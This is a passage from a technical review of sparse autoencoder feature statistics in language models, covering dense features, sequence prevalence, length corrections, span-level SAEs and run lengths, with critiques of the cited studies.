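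A second SAE, trained with a different random seed, had a cluster with nearly the same encoder direction (the similarity between the two clusters' average directions was 0.96). This suggested that the direction was meaningful in the language model, but attempts to interpret it failed.

Another possibility is that these were useless features on their way to dying. When such a feature fires, the L1 penalty pushes its encoder row away from the activation vector that activated it. Over many tokens, these pushes move the row away from the average of those vectors, which could be much the same for every feature and every seed. The encoder rows would then converge, but nothing would make the decoder columns converge, and in this SAE the decoder columns did point in many different directions. When the training procedure forced the weights to be orthogonal to the shared direction, a new cluster formed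 around a different one, which also fits a general pressure better than a specific meaning. But this explanation is at best incomplete, because features on their way to dying should fire less and less, and these began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion training tokens.

Results from later SAEs suggest that the cluster came from a particular combination of model and training method. The same settings on a two-layer model produced truly dead features but few ultra-rare ones. The histogram for Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, has a single hump. Rare features are also not necessarily useless. One of He and colleagues' wider SAEs has a feature that fires only on Brexit, so it is bound to be rare in most text. The closest match in the narrower SAE fires on historical movements in general.

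### Where dense features come from

The firing rates of all features add up to L0, so fewer than $10 \times L_0$ features can fire on more than a tenth of tokens. He et al. aim to keep such features below 2% of the total. With an L0 of 50, there can be fewer than 500 of them, or about 1.5% of the 32,768 features in their narrower SAEs, so those SAEs would meet the target whatever features they learned.

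Sun and colleagues asked whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the activations themselves. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features. They ran the experiment at widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

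With the dense subspace removed, the new SAEs learned almost no dense features, while dense features remained common in the control. Longer training did not remove them either, since their number stayed stable after about the first 100,000 steps.

If training produced dense features regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the remaining directions. The experiment is good evidence that dense features depend on particular directions in the residual stream, but weaker evidence that the language model uses those directions. The control matched the number of features but not the amount of variation removed, and training an SAE to minimise squared error strongly favours representing any direction with large variation, whatever its function.

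Dense features also tend to come in opposite pairs. To measure this, Sun and colleagues define an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\Big(\operatorname{sim}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \operatorname{sim}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ are feature $i$'s encoder row and decoder column. If another feature has an encoder similarity of −0.95 and a decoder similarity of −0.96 with feature $i$, the product is 0.91. Two near-copies would also score highly, since both similarities would be positive, but Sun and colleagues checked and found none. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The pattern holds for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for GPT-2 and Gemma.

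The pairs arise because an SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, so one feature can represent only one side of a quantity that varies in both directions. Representing the full range takes two features, each of which can fire on up to about half of the tokens. The firing record then shows only which side of a middle value the quantity is on, which summarizes a continuous signal poorly but does not make the signal meaningless.

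### What dense features represent

Sun and colleagues looked for known signals among the dense features of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They describe five classes of dense features, in addition to those that track position in the text.

Nullspace features relate to how confident the model's predictions are. At its last step, the language model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The residual stream has a large component along some directions that have almost no direct effect on these scores, called the quasi-nullspace of the matrix. At layer 25, only 0.4% of features have more than a fifth of their encoder row's length in the ten directions with the least direct effect. Three-quarters of those features are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all dense features at that layer.

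These features can still affect the output because the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before the last step (an operation called RMSNorm). A large component in the quasi-nullspace increases that size, so the division shrinks everything else and makes the predictions less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one opposite pair, the entropy of the predictions fell, meaning that the model became more confident. The effect was much smaller when they held the RMSNorm scaling factor fixed. The pair's activation also correlates strongly with entropy. The removal experiment is their best causal evidence that a dense feature has a function, but some other nullspace features had negligible effects.

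Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a given letter. Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that each feature promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most, and kept the features for which at least 90 tokens in either list began with the same character. Layer 25 has 114 such features, but only 21 are dense. One of the dense ones affects words beginning with R and fires on 16% of tokens. Another alphabet feature affects words beginning with "Br" but fires on only 0.6% of tokens, so it doesn't count as dense.

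Meaningful-word features, mostly in early layers, fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than on function words such as "the". On about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, which is labelled by part of speech, this distinction predicts the firings of many dense features with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Narrower categories such as verbs predict them less accurately. PCA features reconstruct the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. One pair of opposite features accounts for most of this reconstruction, and the pair persists when the SAE's width or L0 changes.

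The evidence for the remaining class, context-binding features, is less direct. These features occur in the middle layers, and what they seem to represent depends on the text. One pair of opposite features separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, holding whatever idea is current.

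To test this, they gave the model the beginning of a text and had it write three continuations, one freely and one with each feature of the pair strengthened. A second language model judged whether each continuation was more like the earlier passages where one feature had fired or those where the other had. For several pairs, strengthening a feature usually shifted the continuation towards that feature's passages. When the judge was instead given passages where the features had fired in other texts, it answered "unclear" in 53 to 80% of cases, compared with 2 to 5% for passages from the same text.

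The shift shows that the directions have a causal effect. The rise in unclear answers is weaker evidence for binding, because even if the feature had one fixed, abstract meaning, a continuation about a casino would hardly resemble passages about other subjects. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a meaning.

### The case for penalising dense features

Many researchers regard dense features as a fault in training. He et al. say that if too many features fire frequently, they are likely to be uninterpretable. An SAE is also meant to give a short list of active features for each token, and a feature that is on half the time takes up space in that list without distinguishing one token from another. One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss for features with high firing rates, as McDougall et al. did in Gemma Scope 2. Sun et al. object to such penalties as ad hoc because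 they remove features that represent something in the model. Rajamanoharan, first author on a 2025 proposal for removing high-frequency features, also co-wrote the paper by Sun et al.

Some density comes from the training settings. One SAE in Gao and colleagues' experiments has 2,048 features and a $k$ of 512, so its mean firing rate is 25% whatever the data contain. Training settings probably also contribute to the density of the Pythia SAE in which a tenth of the features fire more than 90% of the time, because a model is unlikely to need that many signals that are nearly always on. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Even the dense features that represent something real may each combine several signals, because the sparsity constraint does little to separate signals that are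 almost always present together.

A penalty removes the dense features but not the directions in the activations that produced them. If a signal is present on every token and no feature may fire on more than 10% of tokens, the SAE needs at least ten features to represent it everywhere. The SAE would have to either split the signal by context, which is the sharding pattern again, or leave part of it in the reconstruction error. Both outcomes would make the firing statistics look better but hide something the model computes.

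On balance, the evidence favours Sun and colleagues' account of where many dense features come from. The penalty may still help someone who wants to label the topics of a text, since an SAE without dense features may well be easier to use for that. But losing a signal such as the one for entropy could be a serious problem for someone tracing how the model arrives at its output. A direct test would compare how well SAEs trained with and without the penalty reconstruct the directions with known functions.

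### Why comparisons have to match on firing rate

Firing rate affects many other measurements. In a common test of an explanation, a judge reads it and predicts whether the feature fires on new tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that this test fails for features that fire very rarely or almost always. If a feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no firings, in which case the prediction "never fires" would be perfectly accurate. If a feature fires on nearly every token, there are almost no silent tokens to reveal a false prediction of firing. Gao and colleagues note a related problem with explanations made of token patterns, which they find trivially easy to produce for dense features. The explanation "fires on every token" covers all the firings of any feature, and its precision equals the feature's firing rate. Differences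 in explanation scores between rare and frequent features therefore partly reflect their firing rates.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tests whether dominant features, those with the largest average share of the total activation, are harder to explain than others. In its test, a judge puts three examples in order of activation strength. The judge got 61.8% of the orderings fully correct for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. But dominant features also fire more often, which could explain the gap by itself. The standard remedy is to compare features that fire about equally often.

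The matched analysis pairs each dominant feature with a less dominant one from the same SAE that has a similar rank by firing rate:

| Largest allowed difference in rank | Dominant features with a partner | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | −1.59 | −2.30 to −0.89 |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | −2.00 | −2.85 to −1.16 |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | −2.07 | −3.07 to −1.07 |
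| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | −2.45 | −3.67 to −1.24 |

The gap remains after matching, so firing rate alone does not account for it. It even seems to grow, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure. Under the strictest rule, nearly half of the dominant features have no partner and drop out (second column). The result provides little evidence about these unmatched features, which probably include many of the densest.

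Studies can also measure firing rate itself, and the danger then is that something else varies with it. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examines how a language model's features change when it is pruned, which means setting some of its weights to zero to reduce the compute needed to run it. They trained one SAE on the original model and another on the pruned one. A feature of the first SAE "survives" if it and a feature of the second are each other's nearest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

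Rare features survived pruning far better than frequent ones. When the smallest 30% of weights in Gemma 3 1B were removed, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features rely on weights that many computations share, so pruning is more likely to damage those features.

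A shared random seed is another possible explanation. SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds had only 1 to 4% of their features in common by this measure, whereas 50 to 80% survived light pruning. Borobia and colleagues take this difference as proof that they are measuring a real effect of pruning. But they used a fixed reference seed to compare conditions, so the two SAEs in each pair may have started from the same random weights. A rare feature gets few updates, so it could count as surviving because it stayed close to its starting point in both SAEs. Song and colleagues compared independent training runs and found the reverse order, with the rarest features matching worst.

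The starting point cannot fully explain the result, since only 22.5% of the rarest fifth of features survived when the same method removed half the weights. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds would show how much it explains. Without that comparison, the result only weakly supports the advice that rare features are safe under pruning.

Borobia and colleagues also found that surviving features matter no more to the model's output than the others. In the unpruned Gemma 3, switching off one feature at a time changed the output by an average KL divergence of 0.695 for the 100 best-matched features and 0.696 for the 100 worst-matched. These two groups were not matched on firing rate either. At the mean rate of 0.7%, a feature fires only about twice in one of their 256-token prompts, so such large and nearly equal changes probably come mostly from the SAE's reconstruction error, which is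 present whichever feature is off.

Rare features are also harder to make fire on purpose. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction in another model. They tested it on 512 features of an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Qwen3.6-27B. With eight attempts per feature, 89% of the features fired, and 6.5% did not fire in any of 64 attempts. The failures were concentrated among rare features. A language model that saw corpus examples of text that activates these features could make them fire, so they were not dead.

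The failures also depended on what the features represent. The method failed for 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of features for topics. Rarity could explain some of this difference if features for lists and tables fire less often than features for topics. Comparing failure rates for list and topic features with similar firing rates would test this. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that for some features the direction alone does not determine the context in which they fire. If so, some features would remain hard to activate even after matching on firing rate.

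## In how many sequences a feature fires

Features A and B in the example record both fire on 20% of tokens, but A fires in one text and B in all four. Sequence prevalence, the share of sequences in which a feature fires at least once, tells them apart:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\,\max_t\, a_{i,s,t}$$

Here $S$ is the number of sequences, and the maximum is 1 if the feature fires anywhere in sequence $s$. A and D have a prevalence of 0.25, and B and C have a prevalence of 1. Prevalence does not count repeat firings within a sequence, so A, which fires eight times, has the same prevalence as D, which fires once. Prevalence is therefore most useful when reported alongside the firing rate.

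### What chance predicts

A prevalence of 0.6 could be high or low, depending on the firing rate and the length of the texts. The simplest null model treats tokens as independent, as the rule of three does, so a sequence of $T$ tokens contains no firing with probability $(1-r_i)^T$. The expected prevalence is therefore

$$1-(1-r_i)^T \approx 1-e^{-r_iT}$$

If a feature fires independently on each token at a rate of 0.001, its expected prevalence, the share of sequences in which it fires at least once, is 63% for sequences of 1,000 tokens. It fires once per sequence on average, but some sequences get two or more firings and others none. If the same firings come in runs of 50, there are only 0.02 runs per sequence on average, and the expected prevalence is about 2%.

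The average number of firings in the sequences where the feature is active is $m_i = r_iT/q_i$. In this example it is 1.6 for independent firings and about 50 for the runs. Dividing the observed prevalence by the expected one gives a ratio that is easier to compare across features with different rates. For the example record, the values are:

| Feature | Rate | Prevalence | Expected prevalence | Ratio | Firings per active sequence |
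|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 8 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 2 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 2 |
| D | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.12 | 1 |

D's ratio is misleading, because a single firing has to fall in exactly one of the four sequences. The formula treats the measured rate as the true probability, which is a poor approximation with so few sequences. A more careful version takes the observed number of firings $c$ and scatters them at random over the $N$ tokens:

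$$1-\binom{N-T}{c}\Big/\binom{N}{c}$$

This gives 0.25 for D and 0.92 for the other three, so D's ratio becomes exactly 1. With hundreds of sequences, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

A low ratio means the firings are concentrated in few texts. The feature may respond to a topic and fire at scattered points in a text about it, or it may fire in one long run. Run lengths, unlike prevalence, can distinguish these cases. A ratio above 1 means the firings are spread more evenly across texts than expected by chance, as when a feature fires once near the start of every text.

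The ratio can fall far below 1 but can't exceed about 1.58, because a feature can't be active in more sequences than it has firings. It reaches that maximum only if the feature fires exactly once in every sequence. For a feature that averages one firing per hundred sequences, the ratio is only 1.005 even when no two firings share a sequence. A ratio near 1 for a rare feature therefore rules out strong clustering but does not show that the firings are independent.

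*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chat model's assistant persona, uses the chance formula to set a cut-off. For certain tokens that occur once per sample, it keeps features that fire in at least 40% of samples. The words "you" and "I" can occur several times, and the study uses only the highest activation in each sample, so a feature has more chances to count. With two occurrences, a rate of 0.40 per occurrence becomes $1-0.6^2 = 0.64$ per sample, so the study raises the cut-off for these words to 60%. But a feature that fires on one "you" probably tends to fire on another in the same text, because the two share a context. If it always fired on both or neither, the correct cut-off would still be 40%, so 60% may be too strict.

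### Document frequency and bursty words

Search engines have used the same statistic for words since the 1970s. A word's document frequency is the number of documents that contain it, and its inverse document frequency (IDF) is a logarithmic weight that is large for words found in few documents. *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)* (Church and Gale, 1995) compares "somewhat" and "boycott", which each appeared about 1,000 times in a collection of Associated Press articles. The document frequency of "boycott" is further from what chance would predict, which Church and Gale argue makes it the better keyword. "Boycott" resembles feature A, and "somewhat" is closer to feature B.

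Linguists call words like "boycott" bursty. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) describes an index of burstiness, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between a word's successive occurrences divided by the mean gap. The index is about 1 for a word scattered at random and higher for one that clusters. In an English Bible, it had no obvious relation to how often a word appeared. In a book with a glossary, the glossary words were on average more than twice as bursty as the book's whole vocabulary. This suggests that a low prevalence ratio could help find features for specific subjects.

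*Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) finds clustering in directions of meaning as well as in single words. In *War and Peace*, for example, the direction associated with military language recurs mainly in certain parts of the book. Topic is a plausible explanation, though the study's controls do not exclude others. An SAE feature can also keep firing after the word that triggered it, whereas a word counts only where it appears, so features may be burstier than words for reasons that have little to do with topic.

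A practical test of document frequency for SAE features comes from Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on three existing neural search models and treated each feature as a word in BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. BM25 weights each word by

$$\text{IDF} = \log\frac{N_d-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

where $N_d$ is the number of documents and $n$ the number that contain the word. For SAE features, $n/N_d$ is the prevalence $q$, so the weight is about $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. A feature that fires in half of all documents gets no weight, and one that fires in more gets a negative one. In the example record, A's weight is 0.85 and B's is −2.20.

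On a benchmark of 15 search tasks, this method scored 0.474 with the Contriever model, compared with 0.415 for the model's own way of ranking. The gain was tiny for the stronger Nomic model (0.526 compared with 0.521), and the score fell from 0.547 to 0.500 for GTE-ModernColBERT. Clavié and colleagues attribute the method's success to document frequencies that roughly follow Zipf's law, as those of words do, apart from a pronounced group of very common features. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because BM25 also limits the credit for repeated firings and adjusts for document length. Still, the results show that prevalence is informative enough to be useful in a working search engine.

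### Correcting for length

A feature has more chances to fire in a longer text. At a firing rate of 0.001, the expected prevalence is 10% in texts of 100 tokens, 63% at 1,000 and over 99.9% at 10,000. Prevalences are comparable only if they were measured on texts of similar length.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use document frequencies to compare datasets in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They run two sets of documents through the same language model and its SAE, then look for the features whose document frequencies differ most. When they compared Grok-4's replies with those of nine other models to the same kinds of chat prompts, Grok-4 appeared to invite further interaction more often (by 46 percentage points) and to clarify ambiguities more often (by 20).

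Almost every feature would have a higher prevalence in the replies of a model that writes longer ones. If a feature has a rate of 0.001 in both datasets, its expected prevalence is 18% in replies of 200 tokens and 45% in replies of 600. Jiang and colleagues had a second language model check each reply for the suggested property. This check guards against wrong labels, but it does not remove the effect of length, because a longer reply also has more room for an invitation or a clarification. Comparing replies of equal length would show how much of the difference remains.

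Their definition of frequency also requires more than one activated token in a document. If a feature fires independently on each token with probability 0.001, this requirement lowers its expected prevalence in 1,000-token texts from 63% to 26%. Any reported prevalence must therefore include the minimum number of firings used to count a text.

The simplest way to correct for unequal text lengths is to cut all texts to the same length. Keeping only the first $L$ tokens of each text favours features that fire early, and taking a random window of $L$ tokens avoids this bias. Either method excludes texts shorter than $L$, which may remove whole kinds of text, such as brief chat messages.

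One can compute prevalence at many window lengths, rather than just one, and plot it as a curve. If a feature's firings are independent across tokens, the curve follows $1-(1-r_i)^L$, where $r_i$ is the feature's firing rate per token and $L$ is the window length, and approaches 1. If the feature fires often in texts on one subject and never elsewhere, the curve levels off at the share of texts on that subject. For example, the prevalence of a tax law feature might reach 2% within 200 tokens and stay there up to 2,000. Measured at a single length, this feature could look like one that is merely rare.

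If the texts must keep their own lengths $T_s$, the expected prevalence is the average of $1-(1-r_i)^{T_s}$ over all sequences. The ratio then accounts for the extra chances to fire in longer texts, but it still depends on length. The tax feature's prevalence stays at 2% while the expected value keeps rising, so its ratio falls as the texts get longer.

### Resampling whole sequences

Because firings cluster within sequences, the sequence is a better unit than the token for estimating sampling error. If the sequences are independent, the standard error of a feature's prevalence $q_i$ over $S$ sequences is $\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)/S}$. For a prevalence of 2% in 1,000 sequences, this is 0.4 percentage points.

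Firing rates, prevalence ratios and firings per active sequence have no such simple formula, but a bootstrap works for all of them:

1. For each sequence, store the number of tokens and the number of firings of each feature.
2. Draw $S$ sequences at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the statistic on this new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
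5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

A resample of four sequences leaves out sequence 1 with probability $0.75^4$, or 32%, and feature A's rate is then zero. If sequence 1 appears twice, the rate is 0.40. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.60. The standard error is 0.17, but resampling the 40 tokens individually would give 0.06.

Feature B has a rate of 0.20 in every resample, so its interval has zero width. That is too narrow, because four texts are too few to establish that B behaves the same way in all texts. A feature that never fires gets an interval from zero to zero, so it is better to apply the rule of three to sequences, which gives an upper bound of about $3/S$.

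If several sequences come from one document or are replies to the same prompt, the program should resample the documents or prompts. To compare two features, or two SAEs on the same texts, it should use the same draw for both, so that unusual texts in a draw affect both alike. These intervals don't cover the variation between SAEs trained with different random seeds.

### Five ways to summarise a span

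Prevalence depends only on whether the feature fires in each text. Other summaries keep more information about the activations $f_t$ on the $T$ tokens of a span, which can be a sentence, a conversation turn or a whole document.

| Summary | Value | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any firing | 1 if any $f_t > 0$ | Presence | Strength and number of firings |
| Maximum | $\max_t f_t$ | The strongest activation | All weaker and repeated firings |
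| Sum | $\sum_t f_t$ | The total, including repeats | Whether it came from one firing or many |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_t$ | The total relative to length | Brief signals in long texts |
| Share of tokens | firings$/T$ | How much of the span is active | Strength |

Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens, one feature fires once with an activation of 10 and another fires on 40 tokens with an activation of 0.5 each time. The first feature ranks higher by the maximum (10 against 0.5), but the second ranks higher by the sum (20 against 10). The first three summaries tend to grow with the length of the text, while the mean and the share do not.

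Jiang and colleagues run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and take each feature's maximum activation over all tokens, which gives an embedding of 65,536 numbers per document. For tasks such as comparing datasets, they reduce each number to whether the feature fired. The maximum suits searches for a property that may appear in only one place, because a long document does not dilute it. It suits diffuse properties less well, since a faint tone on every line can have the same maximum as a faint tone in one phrase. In tests where the datasets had a known difference in genre or tone, the features that differed most between them usually matched it. Jiang and colleagues list how to summarize a feature's activations over a document among the choices that need more benchmarking.

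Clavié et al. found that summing activations gave slightly but consistently better search results than taking the maximum. They suspect that repeated weak activations contain useful evidence that is lost when only the maximum is kept. The best choice probably depends on the task, as a study of conversation turns suggests.

### SAEs trained on whole spans

All five summaries start from an SAE that learned to reconstruct single tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead average the activation vectors over a conversation turn and train the SAE to reconstruct that average:

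$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\bar{x}-\hat{\bar{x}}\|^2$$

Averaging largely cancels details that change from token to token but preserves whatever persists through the turn, such as its topic or style. The SAE is therefore more likely to learn features that describe the whole turn.

Encoding the average activation vector $\bar{x}$ of a turn's tokens can give a different result from encoding each token and averaging the feature's activations. A pre-activation is a weighted sum plus a bias, so a feature's pre-activation on $\bar{x}$ is the mean of its pre-activations on the tokens. If it is 20 on one token and −1 on the other 99, the mean is −0.79, so the feature doesn't fire on $\bar{x}$ even though it fires on one token. With the same encoder and a fixed threshold, any feature that fires on $\bar{x}$ also fires on at least one token.

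Der and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 features and an L0 of 128. They divided the squared error by the vectors' squared length, so an SAE that always outputs zero would score 1. Neither SAE can replace the other, because each was much less accurate on the other's kind of input. On turn averages, the turn-averaged SAE had an error of 0.097 and the token-level SAE 0.355. On single tokens, the token-level SAE had an error of 0.162 and the turn-averaged SAE 1.799, which is worse than outputting zero.

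Der et al. then tested which SAE's features describe a turn better. For the token-level SAE, they summarised each feature by its maximum or summed activation over the turn and kept the top 128. In one test, they gave a language model the descriptions of a turn's features and had it pick out that turn from ten candidates. In another, they gave it two lists of features and had it choose the one that covered a detailed summary of the turn more completely.

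| Features | Correct turn out of ten | Share of comparisons won on coverage | Similarity to the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Token-level, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
| Token-level, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |

Token-level features are better for identifying a turn, because its rare words distinguish it from other turns, while turn-averaged features are better for describing it. The maximum scores better than the sum in the first two columns but worse in the third, which measures how close the feature descriptions are in meaning to the summary. These results only partly support the impression Der and colleagues had from reading the lists, that the sum captured a turn's general character far more reliably than the maximum.

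The size of the advantage in coverage is uncertain. In a separate comparison of four judge set-ups, the share of wins for turn-averaged features ranged from 49.1%, no better than chance, to 83.1%. Der and colleagues consider the lowest result unreliable, and the other three all favour turn averaging. In addition, a language model wrote the descriptions from whole turns for one SAE and from highlighted tokens for the other, which may itself have made the first set sound more like summaries of a turn.

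Averaging has a practical advantage for long texts. The features of a token-level SAE with an L0 of 128 fire 3.8 million times in total on a 30,000-token document, whereas the turn-averaged SAE still uses about 128 features. Der and colleagues found that the turn-averaged features described the contents of two documents of about that length more fully, but they chose these two from about 50.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, extend the idea to ordinary text. They average activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and compare training targets. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average of the chunk it receives. The Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which rewards it for encoding information the two chunks share. A third version combines both targets. All three, and the token-level SAEs used for comparison, have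 65,536 features and use activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the same billion tokens of text.

In random samples of 1,000 features, a language model classified 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features as representing a general concept rather than just a word or format, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two had few words in common. It ranked the right passage in the top five of 749 candidates in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. This task closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, so its advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

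The largest gap is in recognising backtracking, where a text describes someone revising a plan. After rewriting removed typical words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk's best feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the best features of the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. But the rewriting also removed the words that the token-level features had fired on, so the test was harder for them by design. The results also depended on how a feature's activations were summarised. When Wang and colleagues averaged the BatchTopK feature over 128-token chunks before taking the maximum, its detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 percentage points, while its rejection rate for passages with the words but no backtracking rose by 24 points.

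Wang and colleagues also measure whether a feature that fires in one chunk fires in the next. For each feature, the persistence lift is

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{fires in both chunks} \mid \text{same document}) - P(\text{fires in both chunks} \mid \text{different documents})$$

The chunks for the second term have the same lengths as those for the first, so length alone cannot produce a lift. If each sequence in the example record is split after position 5, feature A fires in both halves of sequence 1 but never in halves from two different sequences, so its lift is 0.25. Feature B fires in every half of every sequence, so its lift is zero.

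Cross-Chunk has the highest average lift of the SAEs compared. Lift subtracts the overlap expected by chance, but it still depends on prevalence. If a feature fires in a share $q$ of chunks, its lift can be at most about $q(1-q)$. A feature that fires in 1% of chunks, and always in both chunks of a document or neither, has a lift of 0.0099. A feature that fires in 50% of chunks, and in both chunks of 30% of documents, has a higher lift of 0.05, even though 30% is only slightly above the 25% expected by chance. Dividing by $q(1-q)$ turns the lift into a correlation, which is 1 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second.

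The correction is especially relevant when comparing the two kinds of SAE. A token-level feature counts as active in a chunk if it fires on any of the chunk's tokens (up to 512), whereas a chunk-level feature has only one opportunity to fire per chunk. Their prevalences, and so their highest possible lifts, can differ even if their firings are equally persistent.

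## How long a feature stays active once it fires

Feature A in the example record fires on eight tokens in a row, while the eight firings of feature B never touch. To measure this difference directly, researchers look at runs. A run is an unbroken stretch of consecutive tokens on which a feature fires. If it starts at position $s$ of a sequence and ends at position $e$, its length is

$$\psi = e - s + 1$$

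The feature must be silent just before $s$ and just after $e$, unless the sequence begins or ends there. The example record has these runs:

| Feature | Firings | Runs | Mean run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | one of 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | eight of 1 | 1 |
| C | 8 | four of 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | one of 1 | 1 |

The mean run length is the number of firings divided by the number of runs, so long and short runs count equally. If a feature has nine runs of one token and one run of 91, its mean run length is 10, but 91 of its 100 firings are in the long run. This skew is visible in a histogram of run lengths but not in the mean alone.

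### How long runs are by chance

If a feature fires independently on each token at a rate $r$, each firing is the last in its run of consecutive firings with probability $1-r$. The mean run length is then $1/(1-r)$, which is 1.05 tokens at a rate of 5%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. A dense feature therefore has longer runs than a rare one even if its firings are random.

Shuffling the tokens gives the same kind of baseline without a formula. Shuffling across the whole corpus keeps only each feature's overall firing rate, and gives feature A an average run length of about 1.2 tokens. Shuffling within each sequence also keeps the number of firings in each sequence, so A still fires on eight of the ten tokens in sequence 1. These eight firings form 2.4 runs on average, and they form a single run in one of every 15 shuffles.

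Feature C has much shorter runs, but they are less likely to occur by chance. It fires twice in each of the four sequences, always on the first two tokens. In a shuffled sequence, the two firings are adjacent one time in five, so they would be adjacent in all four sequences only once in 625 shuffles. Runs longer than those in shuffled sequences show that token order matters, but the feature may not carry anything from one token to the next.

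### Broken runs and truncated runs

A run can end even when the feature's pre-activation barely changes. For example, a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 might have pre-activations of 3, 2, 0.9, 2 and 3 on five consecutive tokens. The third value is just below the threshold, so the feature has two runs of two tokens instead of one run of five. Under TopK, a run can also break if enough other features have higher pre-activations on a single token.

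Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, give a geometric reason to expect such breaks. If activations vary locally in $m$ independent directions and an SAE may use only $K \le m$ features per token, an SAE with low error must switch to a different set of features somewhere among nearby points. They also found that the number of directions needed to describe the activations grows along the text, so a fixed $K$ may become more restrictive towards the end. The proof does not show how often the switches happen, and it concerns nearby points, while the vectors at neighbouring tokens are often far apart.

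*Deep Latents, Long Memory* measured how common short breaks are. For a typical feature, 5 to 11% of runs are followed by exactly one silent token and then another run. Bridging these gaps lengthens the mean run by 10 to 44%, depending on the layer. If $\psi_0$ is the mean length before bridging and $p$ the share of runs with such a gap after them, the new mean is

$$\psi_1 = \frac{\psi_0 + p}{1 - p}$$

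because each bridge adds one token and removes one run. With $\psi_0 = 1.8$ and $p = 0.10$, the mean rises to 2.1.

Some of these gaps would occur by chance. If a feature fires independently on each token, the probability that it fires again right after one silent token is its firing rate, $r$. The features in the study have an average rate of 3 to 7% in Gemma 2 2B, so chance could account for much of the 5 to 11%. Bridging the gaps is reasonable, but gaps in the shuffled record should then be bridged too.

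The end of the sequence causes a different error by cutting runs short. Feature A is still firing at position 10, so its true run length is at least 8. Discarding such runs would make the error worse, because long runs are the most likely to reach the end. A better method is to estimate the probability that a run stops after any given token, by dividing the number of stops by the number of firings that have a next token in the record. For C, this gives 4/8, and a mean run of two tokens. A has no stops in seven chances, which is still consistent with a stopping probability of up to 35% and thus a mean run as short as 2.9 tokens. This method assumes that the probability stays constant. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medicine for patients who are still alive when a study ends, lets the probability vary with the length of the run so far.

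### Runs get longer in deeper layers

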